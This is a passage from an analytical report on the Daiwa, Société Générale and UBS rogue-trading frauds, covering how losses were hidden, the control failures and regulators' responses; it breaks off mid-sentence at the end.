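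Ricki Helfer, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gave a more general explanation in her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995), comparing a bank examination to a medical one. Examiners look for warning signs in the bank's books and in what its managers tell them, and investigate further if they find any. They do not do a full audit, and managers who actively deceive them may succeed for a time. This reasonably describes a routine examination, but it excuses less in this case because the Federal Reserve had found warning signs and caught the branch misleading it. Helfer added that the FDIC was considering whether examiners should confirm a sample of trades directly with outside parties, at some extra cost to banks.

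Iguchi's short holidays were another possible clue, though their importance is hard to judge. US supervisors had long encouraged two weeks of consecutive leave, and several examinations criticized Daiwa's separate American trust company for not following such a policy, according to Helfer. She thought similar weaknesses were relevant at the New York branch, which the FDIC did not supervise. The Osaka court rejected the shareholders' argument that the lack of compulsory holidays showed negligence by the directors. Two weeks away might have exposed the shortage if Iguchi's substitute had opened a genuine Bankers Trust statement or had to deliver a bond that was no longer there. Otherwise, the substitute could have worked from the false records without noticing anything.

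### The bank's own cover-up

Sources disagree about when Iguchi's letter reached Akira Fujita, Daiwa's president. Prosecutors said 21 July 1995, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*, while the Osaka court said 24 July. Daiwa told regulators that its senior management learned of the losses on 24 July, according to the regulators' joint statement in the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995). Since 21 July was a Friday and 24 July a Monday, the letter may have arrived before the weekend and reached Fujita after it.

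The difference hardly affects the case against the bank. US rules required it to report suspected crimes within 30 days, and to telephone immediately if the matter was urgent. Even if the 30 days began on 24 July, they ended on 23 August. Time's *Booting Out the Bank* says that Daiwa told Washington on 15 September, but the regulators and the Osaka court both give 18 September, almost four weeks after the deadline.

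Prosecutors said that Iguchi himself proposed the cover-up in his confession, where he suggested ways to falsify records and hide the losses and warned that Daiwa would find it difficult to continue its US business if the authorities found out. Three senior officials telephoned him from Japan on 24 July to ask for his help. In a letter that day, he claimed that if the bank bought back some of the securities he had sold, there was "zero possibility" of Federal Reserve inspectors finding out. He met senior Daiwa officials at the Park Lane Hotel in Manhattan on 28 and 29 July. According to the indictment, a managing director insisted on keeping the loss secret until Daiwa could report its results for the six months ending 30 September.

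The bank now began to falsify records as Iguchi had done. In mid-August it forged Bankers Trust's July statement. At the end of the month it wrote false orders transferring $600 million of Treasury securities from the branch to Daiwa itself, which gave the branch a reason for no longer having them. A week later it said in writing that it needed the transfer to maintain liquidity. American Banker described the arrangement as a pretended loan and a pretended purchase of securities that Iguchi had already lost.

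On 8 August Fujita personally informed the head of the banking bureau at Japan's Ministry of Finance, which did not tell US authorities. Yamada writes that an official replied that it was not a good time to disclose the matter, and that the directors took this as permission to stay silent. The court found insufficient evidence that the ministry had told the directors not to report to US authorities. It also noted that they did not contact an American lawyer until 25 August. According to Helfer, the ministry later conceded that its silence had broken the spirit of the international agreement on sharing supervisory information.

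Takashi Kaiho, who succeeded Fujita in October, defended the delay by saying that the bank had wanted to investigate thoroughly and avoid unsettling the international banking system. The Osaka court agreed that an immediate public announcement would have been dangerous, but held that Fujita should have told the American and Japanese authorities in confidence. At the end of July, Fujita had sent a director to New York, who confirmed that Iguchi had sold securities without permission and that the loss was $1.1 billion. After that, the need to investigate was a weak reason to wait seven more weeks before telling the Federal Reserve.

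On 5 October, three days after the regulators' order, Daiwa disclosed another concealed loss. Its New York trust company had lost about $97 million in trading between roughly 1984 and 1987, and at least some of that trading was unauthorized. Helfer testified that senior managers at both the bank and the trust company had helped falsify records and shift these losses to affiliates in the Cayman Islands. State and federal examiners visited the trust company ten times between October 1984 and January 1994 and criticized its policies and controls each time, but they did not find the losses. As far as the FDIC could tell, the trust company's annual outside audits did not find them either. The episode made Daiwa's promises of reform much harder for the regulators to believe.

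### Closure, guilty pleas and damages

On 2 November 1995 federal and state regulators announced that Daiwa had to close its US banking business within 90 days. The bank agreed to the orders without admitting wrongdoing. The same day a federal grand jury indicted the bank on 24 counts, and prosecutors charged Masahiro Tsuda, the New York branch's former general manager, with conspiring to deceive the Federal Reserve. Kaiho called the bank "the sole victim of Mr. Iguchi's wrongdoing" and denied that senior managers had ordered a cover-up. According to The Spokesman-Review, Iguchi had already told a judge that his superiors directed him to keep hiding the losses. He later gave his own version in a memoir.

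In late February 1996 Daiwa pleaded guilty to 16 of the 24 counts and paid a $340 million fine, then the largest in a US criminal case. The Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Pleads Guilty, Pays Record Fine to Settle Fraud Case* reported that the bank could have faced $1.3 billion in fines if convicted at trial. By then Daiwa had sold most of its US loans and related assets to Sumitomo Bank as part of a $3.37 billion deal. A guilty plea is weaker evidence than a contested verdict, because a company may plead guilty to avoid an expensive and risky trial, but unnamed people familiar with the case told the newspaper that Daiwa had no defense to some of the charges, including its failure to report the loss promptly.

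The shareholders' suit in Osaka helps identify what the bank admitted. Its claim over the fine concerned sixteen counts, which the court treated as the ones Daiwa had accepted. Seven covered the concealment in the summer of 1995, five the forged Bankers Trust statements from June 1993 onward, two the fraud involving customers' securities, and two the deception of examiners. Prosecutors dropped other counts, including those covering the older forgeries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1996), they had acknowledged that four record-keeping charges did not describe crimes under US law.

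| Allegation in the October 1995 order and notice | Basis at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iguchi lost about $1.1 billion and sold the bank's and customers' securities to cover it | His confession; the bank acknowledged the loss | His guilty plea to fraud and embezzlement; the director's findings in New York |
| He could influence the back office and falsify its records | His confession | His guilty plea covered forged records, but the Osaka court found his exact trading methods unclear |
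| The branch misled examiners about separating his duties | The regulators had "reasonable cause to believe" it | The bank's guilty plea |
| The bank knew of the loss by July and failed to report it on time | The bank's own late disclosure | The bank's guilty plea and the Osaka judgment |
| The bank may have knowingly filed a false report on the branch's condition at 30 June | Suspicion | The Osaka court found that Tsuda submitted false reports to the Federal Reserve |

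Tsuda also pleaded guilty to aiding the cover-up and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. The Osaka court later ordered Kenji Yasui, a director who had managed the New York branch, to pay $530 million for losses that proper checks with Bankers Trust could have prevented. It held eleven current and former directors, including Yasui and Fujita, liable for between $70 million and $245 million each over the fine and legal costs. The judges held Fujita liable for what he did after he read the letter. They did not blame him for failing to find Iguchi's trades, because the president of a large bank could rely on the directors in charge of the branch and its inspections.

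## Société Générale, 2005–2008: what the bank's own investigation found

Daiwa's managers kept Iguchi's loss secret for eight weeks, but Société Générale announced Kerviel's on 24 January 2008, four days after it found his position. It spent three of those days selling the position. On the day of the announcement, the executive committee asked the General Inspection, the bank's internal inspection department, to investigate. More than forty employees worked on the inquiry, and their final report, *Mission Green*, came out in May. It is very detailed, in places down to the minute. But the bank was investigating itself, and a criminal inquiry into the same events limited whom the inspectors could interview.

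### Kerviel's job

Kerviel worked on the eight-person Delta One Listed Products desk, where he mainly traded turbo warrants. These are options that expire early if the underlying share or index reaches a set barrier. The client pays roughly the difference between the current price and the strike, and the bank finances the rest. With the DAX at 8,000 and a strike of 7,700, for example, a client pays about 300 points, so a 1% rise in the index adds more than a quarter to the client's stake. The bank buys the underlying asset as a hedge. It earns money from the financing charge and the gap between its buying and selling prices, so it does not need the market to move in either direction.

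In July 2007 Kerviel also began to buy turbos that rival banks had priced too cheaply. For example, he might pay a rival 300 points for the same turbo, with its barrier at the strike, and sell a DAX future at 8,000. Gains and losses from small moves in the index cancel out, but the turbo can lose no more than the 300 points he paid. If the index opens at 7,600 the next morning, he loses 300 points on the turbo, gains 400 on the future and keeps 100. This was genuine arbitrage, and it gave him a legitimate reason to sell DAX futures.

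### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel most often hid a real position by entering a fictitious trade in the opposite direction. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 such trades.

| Product | Supposed counterparty | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Index futures | None, or a placeholder | 620 |
| Shares | A group subsidiary, or a placeholder | 248 |
| Index forwards | Mostly a group subsidiary | 61 |
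| Over-the-counter options | A group subsidiary | 18 |

None of the 620 futures trades listed a real counterparty. The field was blank in 358 of them and contained the word "pending" in the other 262. The front-office system accepted placeholders because a trader may deal with a client not yet in the bank's database. It included these trades in the risk calculation but did not pass them to the back office or the accounts. Staff who compared the systems found mismatches, but Kerviel had canceled the trades by the time they questioned him, and he entered new ones. The inspectors acknowledged that a few of the blank entries may have been honest mistakes.

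Profits on positions that Kerviel had already closed needed different treatment. They were fixed amounts, and a fictitious position whose value moved with the market would not have canceled them for long. So he entered a purchase and a sale of the same number of shares at different prices, neither of them real. In one pair he "bought" 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 and "sold" them at €53:

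2,266,500 × (€53 − €63) = −€22,665,000

No shares were left over, so the pair created a loss without changing the position. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this kind. Their breakdown of one of Kerviel's portfolios in early 2007 shows the effect, in millions of euros:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX futures | −15.3 | +42.4 | −29.9 |
| Forwards, almost all fictitious | +16.5 | −21.7 | +6.1 |
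| SolarWorld shares, fictitious | 0 | −22.6 | +22.6 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Reported profit | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In February the false trades canceled a €42 million gain on futures. In March Kerviel lost €30 million on futures, and the €22.6 million came back when the SolarWorld pair disappeared from the records. Anyone who looked only at the net result saw a small, steady profit. The inspectors dated the pair to 1 March, which does not fit a loss in February. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), which contains their interim findings, gives a more plausible starting date, 27 February.

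Kerviel's remaining method was to enter provisions, which correct the value that the front-office system calculates and do not require a trade. Trading assistants could enter provisions, and the system did not stop traders from entering them too. Nobody checked them before the end of the month. Provisions were normally for tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, but the inspectors found at least nine that hid Kerviel's profits, ranging from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. Six of the nine lasted three days or less. The inspectors could not match those six exactly to his hidden profits and attributed them to the fraud mainly because of their size.

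### The positions and the loss

In July 2005 Kerviel built his first large hidden position, about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed an uncovered overnight position and reprimanded him informally, but did not find the fictitious trades that Kerviel began entering around then. By August 2006 he was hiding about €140 million of positions in shares. The inspectors provisionally estimated the profits at €180,000 for 2005 and €1.8 million for 2006.

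In January 2007 he began selling index futures on a much larger scale. In the table, short positions are futures he had sold, and long positions are futures he had bought.

| Date | Hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | €850 million short |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion short |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion short |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion short |
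| 31 December 2007 | None |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion long |

Kerviel closed the first of the two large short positions in August 2007 and the second by the end of the year. He made €1.5 billion that year. He then began betting on rising prices and, in just over two weeks, bought €49 billion of futures, about 390 times his desk's net limit. The bank lost €6.4 billion, about 13% of their value, when it sold them.

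€1.5 billion − €6.4 billion = −€4.9 billion

Combining the two amounts makes sense because the 2007 profit was real, even though Kerviel had hidden it from the bank's internal reports. The inspectors confirmed the futures positions against outside records but could not do the same for shares, because the bank was still sorting out large discrepancies in its share records.

The trader's bonus depended on his results, but declaring the €1.5 billion profit would have exposed his positions. The profit was more than nine times what the whole Delta One team reported from trading in 2007, and nobody could plausibly have earned it from turbos within a €125 million limit.

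Kerviel declared a small part of the profit. The inspectors traced €39 million of the declared profit to a portfolio in which he had lost €36 million on shares. His declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007. The inspectors could not work out how much of this came from authorized trades, because he mixed them with hidden trades in the same portfolios. His bonus for 2006 was €60,000. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and obtained €300,000.

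### The trading assistant

Kerviel may have had help from a trading assistant in the middle office, who recorded his trades and was supposed to carry out the first checks on them. The assistant reported to the operations division, not to the traders, so on paper the bank had separated trading from checking.

In February the inspectors had found no sign of collusion. By May they had found that the assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, although the trades they itemized add up to only about 11%. Seven provisions of more than €50 million were also entered under the assistant's user number, including one for almost €1.5 billion in January 2008. The inspectors found no case of Kerviel using a colleague's identity without the colleague's knowledge.

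On 31 December 2007, Kerviel's assistant emailed him a valuation of €1,464,129,513, which was within about €23 million of the hidden profit that the inspectors later calculated. The assistant might have entered trades that Kerviel dictated without knowing they were false, but the inspectors argued that he could not have arrived at this figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. They could not question him because of the criminal inquiry, and they left the matter to the courts.

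The assistant's position also weakened other checks, because control staff usually took their questions about a trader to the assistant first. When the middle office asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. Kerviel's explanation therefore seemed to come from someone independent of the front office, which would have misled the middle office even if the assistant had believed it.

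### What managers missed

Kerviel's direct manager resigned on 11 January 2007, and his replacement did not take over until April. The head of Delta One made no interim arrangement for two and a half months. The desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results, and in March Kerviel approved the results for his own main group of portfolios. His position in futures reached about €5.5 billion by the end of that month. The lack of a manager clearly made the fraud easier, but Kerviel had been hiding trades since 2005 and was already short €850 million of DAX futures two days before his manager actually left.

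The new manager had no trading experience. He checked the desk's net position against its limit, as he was supposed to, but the fictitious trades had falsified that figure. He did not regularly consult the database of the day's trades or the program that explained profits and losses. The inspectors thought he could have detected the fraud if he had.

Kerviel's earnings should also have made his superiors suspicious. He claimed €25 million from trading rival banks' turbos. The desk had hedged this business with €916 million of futures and earned an average of 0.6% on them, or about €5.5 million. The inspectors credited Kerviel with €3.1 million of that. At the same margin, he would have needed more than €4 billion of trades to earn €25 million. None of the four levels of management above him asked for a detailed examination.

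Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters of inquiry in November 2007. One question mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts in two hours. The bank's compliance staff sent Kerviel's explanations for verification to his direct manager, who did not react. The letters were limited as a warning because Eurex was not asking about the volume of trading and was mistaken about the direction of his positions. Eurex never responded when the bank suggested a conference call.

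The bank's cash records also contained warning signs. In July 2007 the head of Delta One learned that Kerviel's main portfolio group had borrowed €500 million twice. He asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew the loans, and Kerviel replied that a client's repayment had removed the need. At the end of December the same group had a cash surplus of €1.3 billion. These figures were hard to interpret because they mixed loans, share purchases and trading results. Other groups on the desk sometimes had balances just as large, but none of them did the sort of business Kerviel was supposed to be doing.

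The bank's initial margin deposits were a clearer sign. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for an average of a quarter of the deposits his division had to make through the Frankfurt office of Fimat, the bank's brokerage subsidiary. In early November it accounted for 60%. The middle-office team that arranged the deposits received a daily breakdown by account but did not know that one account held only Kerviel's trades. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to an executive five levels above Kerviel but not to his direct manager.

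Kerviel's heavy use of Fimat was expensive. Brokerage fees for his main portfolio group came to €6.2 million, or 28% of its annual earnings before those fees, but his managers did not look into them. In November, Fimat began investigating the rapid growth of one of its own desks. The investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but Fimat's managers considered this premature.

In October 2007 the risk department reported that the desk had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. It attached a file showing that uncovered overnight positions in the shares of Deutsche Bank, Fortum and Cap Gemini had caused the breach. Kerviel replied to confirm the breach, and his manager did not investigate why he held those shares. On four occasions, the head of Delta One also raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted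 this explanation.

When colleagues pressed him for evidence, Kerviel sometimes forged it. The inspectors identified seven fake emails, supposedly from people at outside firms, which he forwarded to control staff. The bank's email archive contained no such messages from those senders, so a search at the time could have exposed the forgeries.

The inspectors concluded that none of Kerviel's superiors knew about his concealment methods or the size of his positions, which Kerviel later disputed. The bank had a great deal at stake in this conclusion, and the inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left the bank, about the period when the hidden trading began. They did find emails from November 2004 onward in which this manager and Kerviel discussed positions that Kerviel opened and closed within the day. So at least one superior knew that Kerviel was going beyond his job,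 even if he did not know about the overnight positions.

### The missing controls

Control staff noticed many of Kerviel's false entries. Looking back through emails, the inspectors counted 74 alerts about his trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and established no link for the other 10. In June 2007, for example, accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and those of ClickOptions, the subsidiary Kerviel used most often as a false counterparty. They asked for an explanation, were told that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not inform their superiors.

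The inspectors' central finding was that the employees who handled discrepancies had mostly followed their procedures. They found only three exceptions, one in the operations division and two in a support team that looked into breaches of counterparty limits. The procedures generally required staff to resolve a discrepancy, and Kerviel could resolve it for them by canceling or changing the trade. Nothing required them to check his explanation or to tell a superior when the amount was large.

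The bank also lacked the checks that would have been most useful. Nobody monitored any of the following:

- canceled or modified trades
- trades with deferred start dates
- trades with placeholder counterparties
- positions with a large gross value
- provisions entered and removed within the month

Each of Kerviel's methods depended on at least one of these gaps, and the inspectors thought the missing checks would probably have exposed him. This seems right, at least for cancellations. He had to cancel his fictitious trades before anyone tried to confirm or settle them, so a list of canceled trades grouped by trader would have shown hundreds under his name.

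The number of alerts is easy to overinterpret because the inspectors compiled the list afterward from the work of several departments and gave no comparable figure for honest traders. The market risk team raised 25 of the 74 alerts and blamed recurring problems with recording trades. That explanation was believable in 2007, when the desk's trading volume doubled and the middle office was chronically short of staff. Kerviel also varied his methods to avoid repeatedly dealing with the same people.

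The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the control failures for a committee of three independent directors. PwC (2008) was more critical of the bank's culture than the inspectors were. It found that control staff had too few resources and too little seniority to challenge the traders. They also assumed that an explanation was true if it resolved the discrepancy. Traders in Delta One regularly exceeded their limits, smoothed their results and transferred profits to one another. PwC did not investigate the fraud itself or formally review the inspectors' work, so its report does not independently confirm the facts.

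PwC qualified the central finding by noting that the General Inspection had already identified some of the weaknesses Kerviel exploited. The bank had been slow to fix them, as Barings had been after its 1994 audit. PwC also noted that a group directive called for a daily check that risks, earnings and positions were consistent with one another. The bank's procedures did not properly reflect this directive, and nobody did the check for Kerviel's desk. The lack of controls therefore explains the failures in the back and middle offices better than those of Kerviel's managers, who already had the information they needed.

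### How a capital calculation exposed him

At the end of 2007, Kerviel had no index position left to hide, but he still had to hide the €1.5 billion profit. He offset it with eight false forwards that showed a matching loss. On 31 December their supposed counterparty was ClickOptions, a company in the Société Générale group, so the bank's daily report showed no risk that the counterparty would fail to pay. In the first days of January, Kerviel had the counterparty changed to a small outside broker and supplied forged documents to support the change.

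The change created a problem he seems not to have foreseen. Banks have to hold capital against the chance that a counterparty will default, and Société Générale had no agreement to collect collateral from this broker. The false trades were also huge, averaging about €40 billion in nominal value according to the inspectors' interim figures.

On 7 January the daily counterparty report showed a very high risk on the broker. The next day a member of the support team asked Kerviel about it, and she later admitted she had not understood his answer. He canceled the forwards on the evening of 9 January and asked his assistant to enter a provision in their place the following morning. The alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the problem solved.

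But the back office had sent its records to the accountants for the regulatory capital calculation late in the morning of 8 January, when the records still included the forwards. On 15 January the calculation produced an implausible figure for the broker, about €3 billion too high. The support team told an accountant that Kerviel had canceled the trades, but the accountant kept asking because the bank still had to decide whether to include them in its year-end figures. Several departments exchanged emails over the next two days. One assumed that another had approved the trades, and an employee who telephoned Kerviel several times could not understand his explanations.

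At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel claimed that the real counterparty was a different bank. He had learned that the missing collateral agreement was causing the trouble, and his new story reduced the figure to about €390 million. Two staff members then asked him for a signed contract or another document that the legal department had approved. On 18 January the accountants took the matter to the trading division, where an employee was surprised by the size of the trades and the choice of a broker as counterparty. Kerviel produced another forged email. That evening a manager suggested calling a contact at the other bank on Saturday, 19 January, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist. By Sunday the bank had found the €49 billion position.

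Kerviel had been building up that position the whole time. The daily report had flagged the false forwards eleven days before the decisive meeting, but canceling them was enough to close the alert. He could not change the accountants' copy of the records that way. If he had canceled the forwards two days earlier, the capital calculation would probably have missed them. Even after the calculation included them, the bank got a reliable answer only when somebody asked the supposed counterparty directly. Daiwa could have uncovered Iguchi's forged statements the same way.

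### The fine and the new controls

The Banking Commission, then France's banking supervisor, sent its own inspectors to Société Générale on 25 January. It later reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million for internal control failures, without deciding whether the trades were fraudulent, according to a legal commentary in Revue Banque. The fine was less than a thousandth of the loss. The Commission published the decision in its official bulletin that July (Commission bancaire, 2008). The decision is useful as evidence mainly because an outside authority had made its own inspection and also found the bank's controls deficient.

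Société Générale's *Rapport du Conseil d'administration à l'Assemblée générale* (2008) put the cost of new controls at more than €100 million over two years, with nearly 200 people working on them. PwC examined the first ten measures at the end of April 2008 in businesses that employed 41% of the investment bank's traders. The equities division, where Kerviel had worked, was already checking canceled trades and deferred start dates and confirming trades between group companies. Its limits on gross positions were not fully in place because the daily reports were still unreliable.

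The bank had also tightened its monitoring of holidays, but employees in Asia had to take only five consecutive days off. PwC recommended ten for those in high-risk jobs, as in the other locations it reviewed. Because of technical problems, the bank had not yet introduced a check on initial margin and margin calls for each group of portfolios, so it still could not routinely monitor the cash that a position like Kerviel's required.

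## UBS London, 2008–2011: what the regulators' investigation found

After Kerviel's loss, UBS checked whether its own traders could do the same. Its operational risk staff carried out a detailed review in July 2008 and found no weakness that someone could systematically exploit over a long period. By December 2008, Kweku Adoboli was hiding unauthorized trades on the exchange-traded funds desk in London. He continued until September 2011, when UBS announced a loss of $2.3 billion.

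The FSA published its notice on UBS in November 2012, within a week of Adoboli's conviction for fraud. FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, gave its conclusions in *UBS trading losses in London* (2012). Both regulators used the findings of independent investigators who concentrated on 1 June to 14 September 2011, so they say little about the previous two and a half years. They report that Adoboli consistently hid trades during that earlier period too, but in much smaller amounts.

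### Real futures and false trades

Shares in an exchange-traded fund (ETF) trade on an exchange, and many ETFs track a share index. A desk that sells ETF shares to a client can buy futures on the same index as a hedge, so large futures positions were normal on Adoboli's desk. In a statement on 18 September 2011, UBS (2011) said he had speculated in futures on the S&P 500, DAX and EuroStoxx indexes. False ETF positions had made the futures look like part of a hedged portfolio.

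Adoboli used three main methods. To illustrate them, suppose a trader buys $500 million of S&P 500 futures and loses $10 million when the index falls 2%.

The trader can delay recording the purchase. Adoboli's real futures trades went into UBS's futures settlement system, but he was late entering them in the front-office risk system. In the example, the exchange has confirmed the trade and the settlement staff have a correct record of it, but managers' reports show neither the $500 million position nor the $10 million loss. Anyone who compares the two systems finds a break, but it looks like slow paperwork.

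A trader can also record a false sale of $500 million of futures to another desk in the same bank, which brings the reported net position to zero. In a real internal trade, one desk records a sale and the other records a purchase. UBS's front-office system accepted one record without the other, with the counterparty given only as "internal". No outside firm should know about an internal trade, and the back office can't ask the other desk because the entry doesn't name one. The missing record will be found only if the bank checks that its internal purchases and sales match. In October 2011, UBS admitted that its checks on trades between desks had not worked effectively (UBS, 2011).

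With a false ETF trade, the trader can hide both the position and the loss. If a fund tracks the S&P 500 and its shares have fallen from $100 to $98, the trader records a sale of five million shares at the old price:

5,000,000 × ($100 − $98) = $10,000,000

This false gain cancels the loss on the futures, and the false sale offsets the futures position, which is now worth $490 million. UBS had no automatic filter for very large trades or trades priced away from the market price. A trader could also change a trade's price in the risk system without changing it in the system that recorded deals.

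Ordinary share trades settle within days, and a false sale is then exposed because nobody pays for the shares. Adoboli postponed this by giving some of his false ETF trades a deferred settlement date. UBS's equities business was meant to confirm trades directly with the counterparty if they settled more than 15 days after the trade date. But UBS disclosed that this control "was not operating" at the end of 2010, and that its monitoring of cancellations and changes to these trades was also no longer effective. A trader could therefore keep replacing a false sale before it was due to settle, as Kerviel had done with his forwards. UBS declined to explain how the controls had broken down, according to the trading magazine The Trade.

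UBS must also have paid margin on the real futures as they lost money. The FSA did not discuss whether anyone examined those payments.

Adoboli also held back some of his profits in a reserve he called the "umbrella", which he could release into the desk's results after a bad day. John Hughes, the most senior of the desk's four traders, knew about it. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority, successor to the FSA, banned Hughes from working in regulated finance. Its notice quotes chat messages from January 2011 onward. Hughes said he felt "a bit sick" when he learned of the umbrella, but within three weeks he supported it. He suggested how to divide a day's profit between the umbrella and the reported results, and in April he asked for money to cover a loss of his own. He usually reported the desk's daily profit. He admitted to "lying every day" to managers and believed that none of them knew.

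The regulator held that Hughes's silence had prevented UBS from identifying the unauthorized trading. UBS had other chances to find it, but a warning from Hughes in January would have come about five months before the trading that UBS blamed for the loss. The evidence against him is strong because the messages were written at the time and he admitted what they meant.

### A new supervisor in New York

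In April 2011 UBS moved the desk into a new division, Global Synthetic Equities. The desk's new supervisor worked in New York, whereas the previous one had sat near the traders in London. UBS planned to transfer the desk's support staff and systems in stages before September, but had not finished when the losses came to light.

UBS supervised its traders partly through a computer system called the Supervisory Control Portal, which produced reports on canceled, amended and late trades for supervisors to approve. The desk's ETF report kept going to the previous supervisor in London. FINMA found that he acknowledged the warnings even though he was no longer responsible for the desk. The futures report did not work until 26 August 2011, and then went only to the desk's own traders. Operations staff could also flag items for a supervisor by hand, but apparently never did.

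The new supervisor did know that the desk was making much more money. Its revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. (The FSA's wording could also mean $52 million for the first half of the year. But a court report, *Adoboli's ETF desk was an 'oasis of profit'*, put the desk's profit for those six months at more than $60 million, which fits the quarterly reading better.)

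UBS expected the desk's revenue to rise somewhat because the desk had moved and had higher limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. The desk was earning $52 million a quarter, or about $800,000 every trading day, which was 0.8% of the largest net position it could hold during the day. Client business could account for some of this, but the FSA concluded that the desk's end-of-day positions could not explain its profits. Neither the desk's managers nor product control asked for a detailed explanation. FINMA's *Unauthorised trading* (2011), guidance issued that December, required Swiss trading banks to fully explain particularly high profits as well as losses.

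Managers also learned that the desk had exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one occasion Adoboli told his New York supervisor that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, at least twice his intraday limit. The supervisor congratulated him. According to the FSA, the supervisor also made clear that the desk needed permission for such positions and informed his own superior. FINMA said the reminder came only later. On another occasion Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to exceed his overnight limit. Managers took no specific action on the other two breaches, and nobody disciplined the desk for any of the four.

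FINMA also criticized UBS for giving Adoboli pay rises and bonuses, and for accepting him onto a junior management program, even though he had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules. These rewards gave him good reason to think that UBS cared more about his profits than about whether he kept to his limits.

### How staff handled the breaks

Operations staff saw their main job as helping the traders. When they found a break, they worked with the front office to clear it and generally did not question the trader's explanation. Much of the information they gave managers was about efficiency and tidy records, and was not designed to show whether one trader or desk was producing a suspicious pattern.

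This attitude was especially harmful because Adoboli's desk was known for breaks, so junior staff expected them and did not investigate or report them. FINMA found that the problem was common knowledge in the London trading room, but that nobody discussed it with product control or senior management. From June 2011 the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion, yet staff still excused them as the result of the desk's untidy record-keeping.

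The FSA suggested that some middle-office staff may have sided with traders because they wanted front-office jobs. That is plausible, but the investigators did not examine whether this motivated specific individuals.

| Date in 2011 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July to August | A reconciliation showed a one-sided internal futures trade | A junior operations employee accepted Adoboli's explanation, and Adoboli later reversed the trade |
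| 8 August | Late entry of real futures trades had caused breaks | The supervisor told operations that Adoboli would deal with the positions that day |
| 11 August | A CHF 209 million break from July was still open at the deadline for clearing it | Staff reported it to senior people in the division on 19 August |
| 19 August | More one-sided internal futures had caused breaks | Managers told Adoboli in writing that the practice was unacceptable |
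| 24 August | A risk committee discussed the CHF 209 million break | It concluded that no money was at risk |
| 31 August | Adoboli cleared the break himself | Operations confirmed the next day that no position remained |

Adoboli's explanation for the breaks on 19 August was a warning sign. He said that he was building a position for an ETF provider and had been too busy to enter the ETF trades, so he had entered internal futures instead. He was telling his managers that he had recorded trades that had not happened. They objected to the practice but did not properly investigate it.

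Product control found the CHF 209 million break in a month-end check of the balance sheet. Staff in operations and product control asked Adoboli about it before formally requesting an explanation on 24 August. When he cleared it a week later, the bank still had no independent account of its cause.

Product control could suspend a profit or loss, leaving it out of the daily figures, if it came from a booking error, a late entry or a delayed price. Adoboli usually told the product controllers himself which amounts to suspend. In August 2011 he requested $1.6 billion of suspensions, and a junior product controller neither challenged them adequately nor referred them to a superior. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately. FINMA described one case in which the trading systems showed losses of $1 billion. Adoboli called them booking errors and promised to correct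 them, and product control accepted his explanation and removed the losses.

Control staff eventually questioned Adoboli about his positions, and he revealed the trading on 14 September, according to UBS. The co-heads of global equities resigned in October (White and Bosley, *UBS equities heads quit as bank admits mistakes*). In a memo quoted in Computer Weekly's *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti*, the interim chief executive wrote that the bank's systems had detected "unauthorised or unexplained activity" but that staff had not investigated it sufficiently. That is a fair description of the breaks, but it does not cover the confirmation control for trades with deferred settlement, which UBS admitted later that month had not been operating. FINMA also found that staff had failed to produce an important control report for several months without anyone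 noticing.

### What UBS had already learned about itself

The 2008 review was more critical than its main conclusion suggests. UBS's operational risk staff identified three weaknesses and suggested a separate review of controls in the ETF business because of its complexity. In December 2010 they checked what had happened since.

| Finding in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | What happened in 2011 |
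|---|---|---|
| Reports on canceled and amended trades did not help identify abnormal trading | The Supervisory Control Portal had made supervisors better at this | The futures report did not work until 26 August |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | Reporting and supervision had improved, partly because of the portal | The desk's ETF report went to its previous supervisor |
| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Staff accepted Adoboli's explanations for breaks and suspensions |
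| A review of the ETF business might be worthwhile | It was unnecessary because internal audit had recently covered the desk | The $2.3 billion loss arose on that desk |

By December 2010, Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years. The conclusions that month mostly concern the new system and training UBS had introduced. The FSA mentioned no test of whether the portal would catch a false trade or deliver its reports to the right person. That month, the bank's control for confirming trades with deferred settlement was not operating.

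The gaps are harder to excuse because the 2008 review came two months after Société Générale's inspectors published their final report. Adoboli used close equivalents of the deferred dates and placeholder counterparties described in that report. UBS did not say when it stopped confirming trades with deferred settlement, so it may still have been confirming them properly in 2008. Even so, the bank needed a way to notice when that control stopped.

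Dropping the ETF review was a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work only if the audit had examined the same risks. The FSA did not identify the audit that UBS relied on, but it described one from June 2010, which found that:

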